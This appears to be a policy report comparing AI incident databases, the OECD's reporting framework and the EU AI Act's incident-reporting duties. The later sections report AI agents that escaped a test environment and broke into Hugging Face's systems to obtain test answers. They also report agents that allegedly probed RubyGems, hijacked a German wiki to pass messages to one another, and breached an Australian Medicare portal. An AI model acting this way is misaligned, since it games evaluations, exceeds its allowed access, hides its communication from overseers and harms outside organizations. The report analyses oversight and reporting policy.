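Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. It also reports that the AI Incident Database, a separate project in which human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in the whole of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the editors produce better records, but they work more slowly and their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

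Both databases are growing, but neither measures how much harm AI does. More people use AI every year, so the number of harmful events could rise even if each use became safer. Journalists also write more about AI now, and are more likely to mention it when a fraudster or a carmaker has used it. The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more articles about share prices and new products would lower the share without preventing any harm. To measure risk, researchers would need to know how often people use each kind of system and how often it harms them.

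The OECD changed its method in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older system, whose definition included even "deviations from expected performance". In tests, that system scored about 90% at detecting incidents but only 57% at identifying the type of harm. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with the new method, but its current methodology page gives no accuracy figures for it. A jump in the series around November 2024 could reflect the change in method.

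Trends within the data are more useful, though they too measure media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and finds that some themes are taking a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. According to TIME, a researcher is working with the AI Incident Database and others on a way to interpret such noisy data using techniques from disease surveillance.

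The OECD's *AI Incidents* page acknowledges that media reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents, since many never become public. The three invented cases illustrate which incidents are likely to be missing. The hospital case might reach a newspaper if the patient sued, but she may never learn that an AI system had ranked her. The water utility has little reason to publicize a shutdown that did not happen. The laboratory finding will stay secret unless the developer publishes it or an employee leaks it. News coverage is best at identifying harms that are visible, dramatic or linked to a famous name, so AIM can show that a kind of harm exists but not that it is rare.

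### The common reporting framework

The OECD already has the form it intends to use for open submissions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: AIM, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others that they considered essential. The OECD published the resulting 29 criteria in February 2025.

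The criteria fall into eight groups. Nine criteria cover basic facts about the incident and who is reporting it, four the harm, three the people and rights affected, and four the economic setting. One covers training data, three the AI model, and two the system's task and degree of autonomy. The last three cover steps taken in response, instructions for reproducing the incident, and any other information.

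Only seven criteria are mandatory. The patient in the hospital case could complete them like this:

| Mandatory criterion | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Hospital AI ranks sepsis patient as non-urgent |
| Description | The system gave me low priority, the nurse followed it, and I lost my leg after a long wait |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Contributing factor; overreliance |
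| Submitter | Name of role, contact details and "affected stakeholder" |
| Supporting material | Medical records and the hospital's letter of explanation |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Physical |

She could add that the incident occurred in healthcare, that a human made the final decision and that the hospital has stopped using the system. But she would not have to give the date, the country, or the name of the system or its developer. Making these details optional is reasonable for a patient who does not know which product the hospital bought, but it would be far too lenient for the developer, who has that information. Perset and colleagues address this by letting authorities make more criteria mandatory.

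The form puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in a single option, so it doesn't distinguish a nurse who trusts a ranking too much from a criminal who abuses a chatbot. The patient would have to explain the difference in the text box. The framework standardizes what a report contains so that a country with its own reporting law can share comparable data with others, but it creates no duty to report and sets no deadline.

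### How AIM relates to Principle 4

The OECD runs both AIM and the Hiroshima reporting framework, but AIM's published method does not include collecting Hiroshima submissions. The submissions would not fit in AIM anyway, because the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* collects descriptions of practice, while each AIM entry describes a particular event. A company's answers could reach AIM only if a journalist wrote about them and the software classified the article as describing an incident or hazard.

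Perset and colleagues mention the connection only as future work, suggesting that organizations would be more likely to use the two frameworks if it were clearer how they align. The simplest link would be to let developers submit incidents to AIM in the common format and cite those entries in their Hiroshima reports. Readers could then compare a company's stated policy with at least some of the events it had disclosed. This would depend on the OECD opening AIM to submissions and on companies choosing to report events the press had not already found.

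## Incident duties under the EU AI Act compared with Principle 4

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some incident reporting mandatory. Companies must report "serious incidents" to a regulator or face fines. Article 55 applies this duty to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies a similar one to makers of AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment or emergency care.

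### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

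This resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except that under the Act a breach of fundamental rights obligations doesn't have to be serious to qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. For example, it is unclear whether hackers who enter a company's servers without damaging anything have seriously harmed its property.

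The Act has no equivalent of the OECD's "AI hazard" category, so companies have no duty under it to report near misses. Of the three invented cases used above to test the OECD's definitions, only the hospital case is a serious incident under the Act, because the other two harmed nobody.

### The two reporting routes

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since August 2025.

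The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The figures come from Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign and use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories count the days from when they learn that their model was involved.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The maximum time allowed for a first report is almost the same on both reporting routes.

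| Outcome | Article 55, under the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries |

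Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that the provider can send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. In the hospital case, the provider would probably have to report even though a nurse had accepted the ranking, because the Act covers indirect causes. If the ranking tool were also a medical device, the provider would report the harm to the patient's health through the separate system for such devices.

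Under the Code, a provider's first report on a general-purpose model should give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It should also describe the provider's response and recommend any action by the authorities. A root-cause analysis can follow, along with any related patterns the provider has noticed, including near misses. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should weaken one legal reason for not reporting.

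The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 for consultation in September 2025 and does not appear to have finalized it. One submission to the consultation, described in Tech Policy Press, objected that the draft assumes a single system, a single failure and a simple line from cause to harm. The objection now looks well founded, since several of the 2026 incidents involved many AI agents working together.

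Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, and it specifically protects trade secrets and other intellectual property. The authorities can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company has filed a report, but not what the report contains.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time for the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules, in Chapter III, now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and emergency care, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys.

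The amendment did not defer Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. Until those rules start to apply, a regulator would struggle to show that any provider owed it a report, so the best reading is that the duty takes practical effect on the two later dates. The Act's transitional rules also mostly exempt high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that buys its ranking system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the provider ever coming under Article 73.

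The amendment also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office supervises certain systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and new Article 75(1a) sends some reports about high-risk systems to it instead of to a national authority. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on one of its own models, a single office could examine both the tool's failure and the underlying model. This change is sensible, but it too will matter little before December 2027.

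For now, only Article 55 has much force of the two duties. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can require a provider to reduce risks, ask it in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the AI was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face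 breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. Part of the dispute concerns the models' release status. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the case probably falls outside the Act because it was an internal test of an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 covers models already on the market.

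The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. An escape fits this exception poorly, because the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither planned nor intended.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, argues more convincingly that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in this case, because it was already on sale in Europe. The Code's deadlines depend on whether a provider's model was involved, directly or indirectly, so a supporting role would be enough, even though OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible.

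The dispute is also about harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did not breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. However, OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting this kind of event. The company could hardly have complied with the Code without reporting the attack, however a court might interpret Article 3(49).

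Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If every model involved had been unreleased, the best argument against applying the testing exemption would have been lost. If the models had left their test environment and moved around the internet without breaking into anything, there would have been no breach to report either. Containment would still have failed in the same way, and that failure is what a regulator most needs to know about.

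Küsters thinks the Commission could close this gap by explaining, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that arise before release. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Guidance would be quicker, but it can only interpret the Act. If Article 2(8) does exempt these tests, only an amendment can bring them under the Act.

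The AI Office can also request information without waiting for an incident report. It sent its first formal requests to general-purpose model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

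In its latest step, reported in November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had not announced a fine.

These requests partly address Herbosch's concern, because a company that doesn't have to report an incident may still have to explain it. But the AI Office can only ask about incidents it knows about. A company could also refuse by citing the testing exemption, which some lawyers believe places such tests entirely outside the Act.

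### The RubyGems incident

Independent security researchers revealed on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A week later, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

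Whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on what the agents did. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no serious incident to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but an attempt that damaged nothing would still be hard to fit into Article 3(49), and the Code's five-day deadline applies only to an actual breach. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. That seems likely, and a narrow reading is quite defensible under Article 3(49).

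The Commission has announced no separate action on RubyGems, but it asked in November about the number of incidents, which should oblige OpenAI to give its own account of the case. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its incident reporting.

A third case shows how little outsiders can check. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the incident but would not say when it was received. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The contents of such reports are confidential, but the Commission could publish the date of each filing and the incident it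 concerns without revealing trade secrets.

Outside researchers found both the RubyGems and the wiki incidents. A duty to report cannot help when a company doesn't know what its own agents are doing. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code already lists public forums and software repositories among the places a provider may monitor after release. A provider that monitored them would have had a fair chance of noticing both incidents.

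### How the duties compare with Principle 4

| | Principle 4 | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organizations developing advanced AI | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Not defined | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system |
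| Recipient | Other developers, industry, governments, civil society and academia, with no office named | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Deadline | None | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Immediately once a link is likely; at most 2 to 15 days |
| Confidentiality | Left to the organization, which should protect intellectual property | Authorities bound by Article 78 | Authorities bound by Article 78 |
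| Sanction | None, though the OECD can delist an organization that contradicts its own report | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fines of up to the same amount, according to Latham & Watkins; orders and withdrawals |

The Act is much stronger on incident reporting, but Principle 4 covers more kinds of information and more recipients, and it asks developers to warn one another. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could satisfy Article 55 by telling only the AI Office, even if a rival with the same weakness in its test environment heard nothing. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons across the industry or to let independent investigators examine an incident. The AI Office may issue a warning itself, but it would first have to understand the failure well enough to explain it.

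Principle 4 also covers dangerous capabilities, evaluation results and attempts to get around safeguards, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A laboratory that found its model could help a novice make a virus would have findings to share under Principle 4 but no serious incident to report under the Act. The AI Office might still learn of the danger, because signatories of the Code send it a report on each new model's risks. Academics, civil society groups and rival developers are not entitled to the full findings.

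The Act also requires reports to European authorities, while Principle 4 refers to governments in general. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologized, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Principle 4 set no deadline for notifying Australia and designated no office to receive the report.
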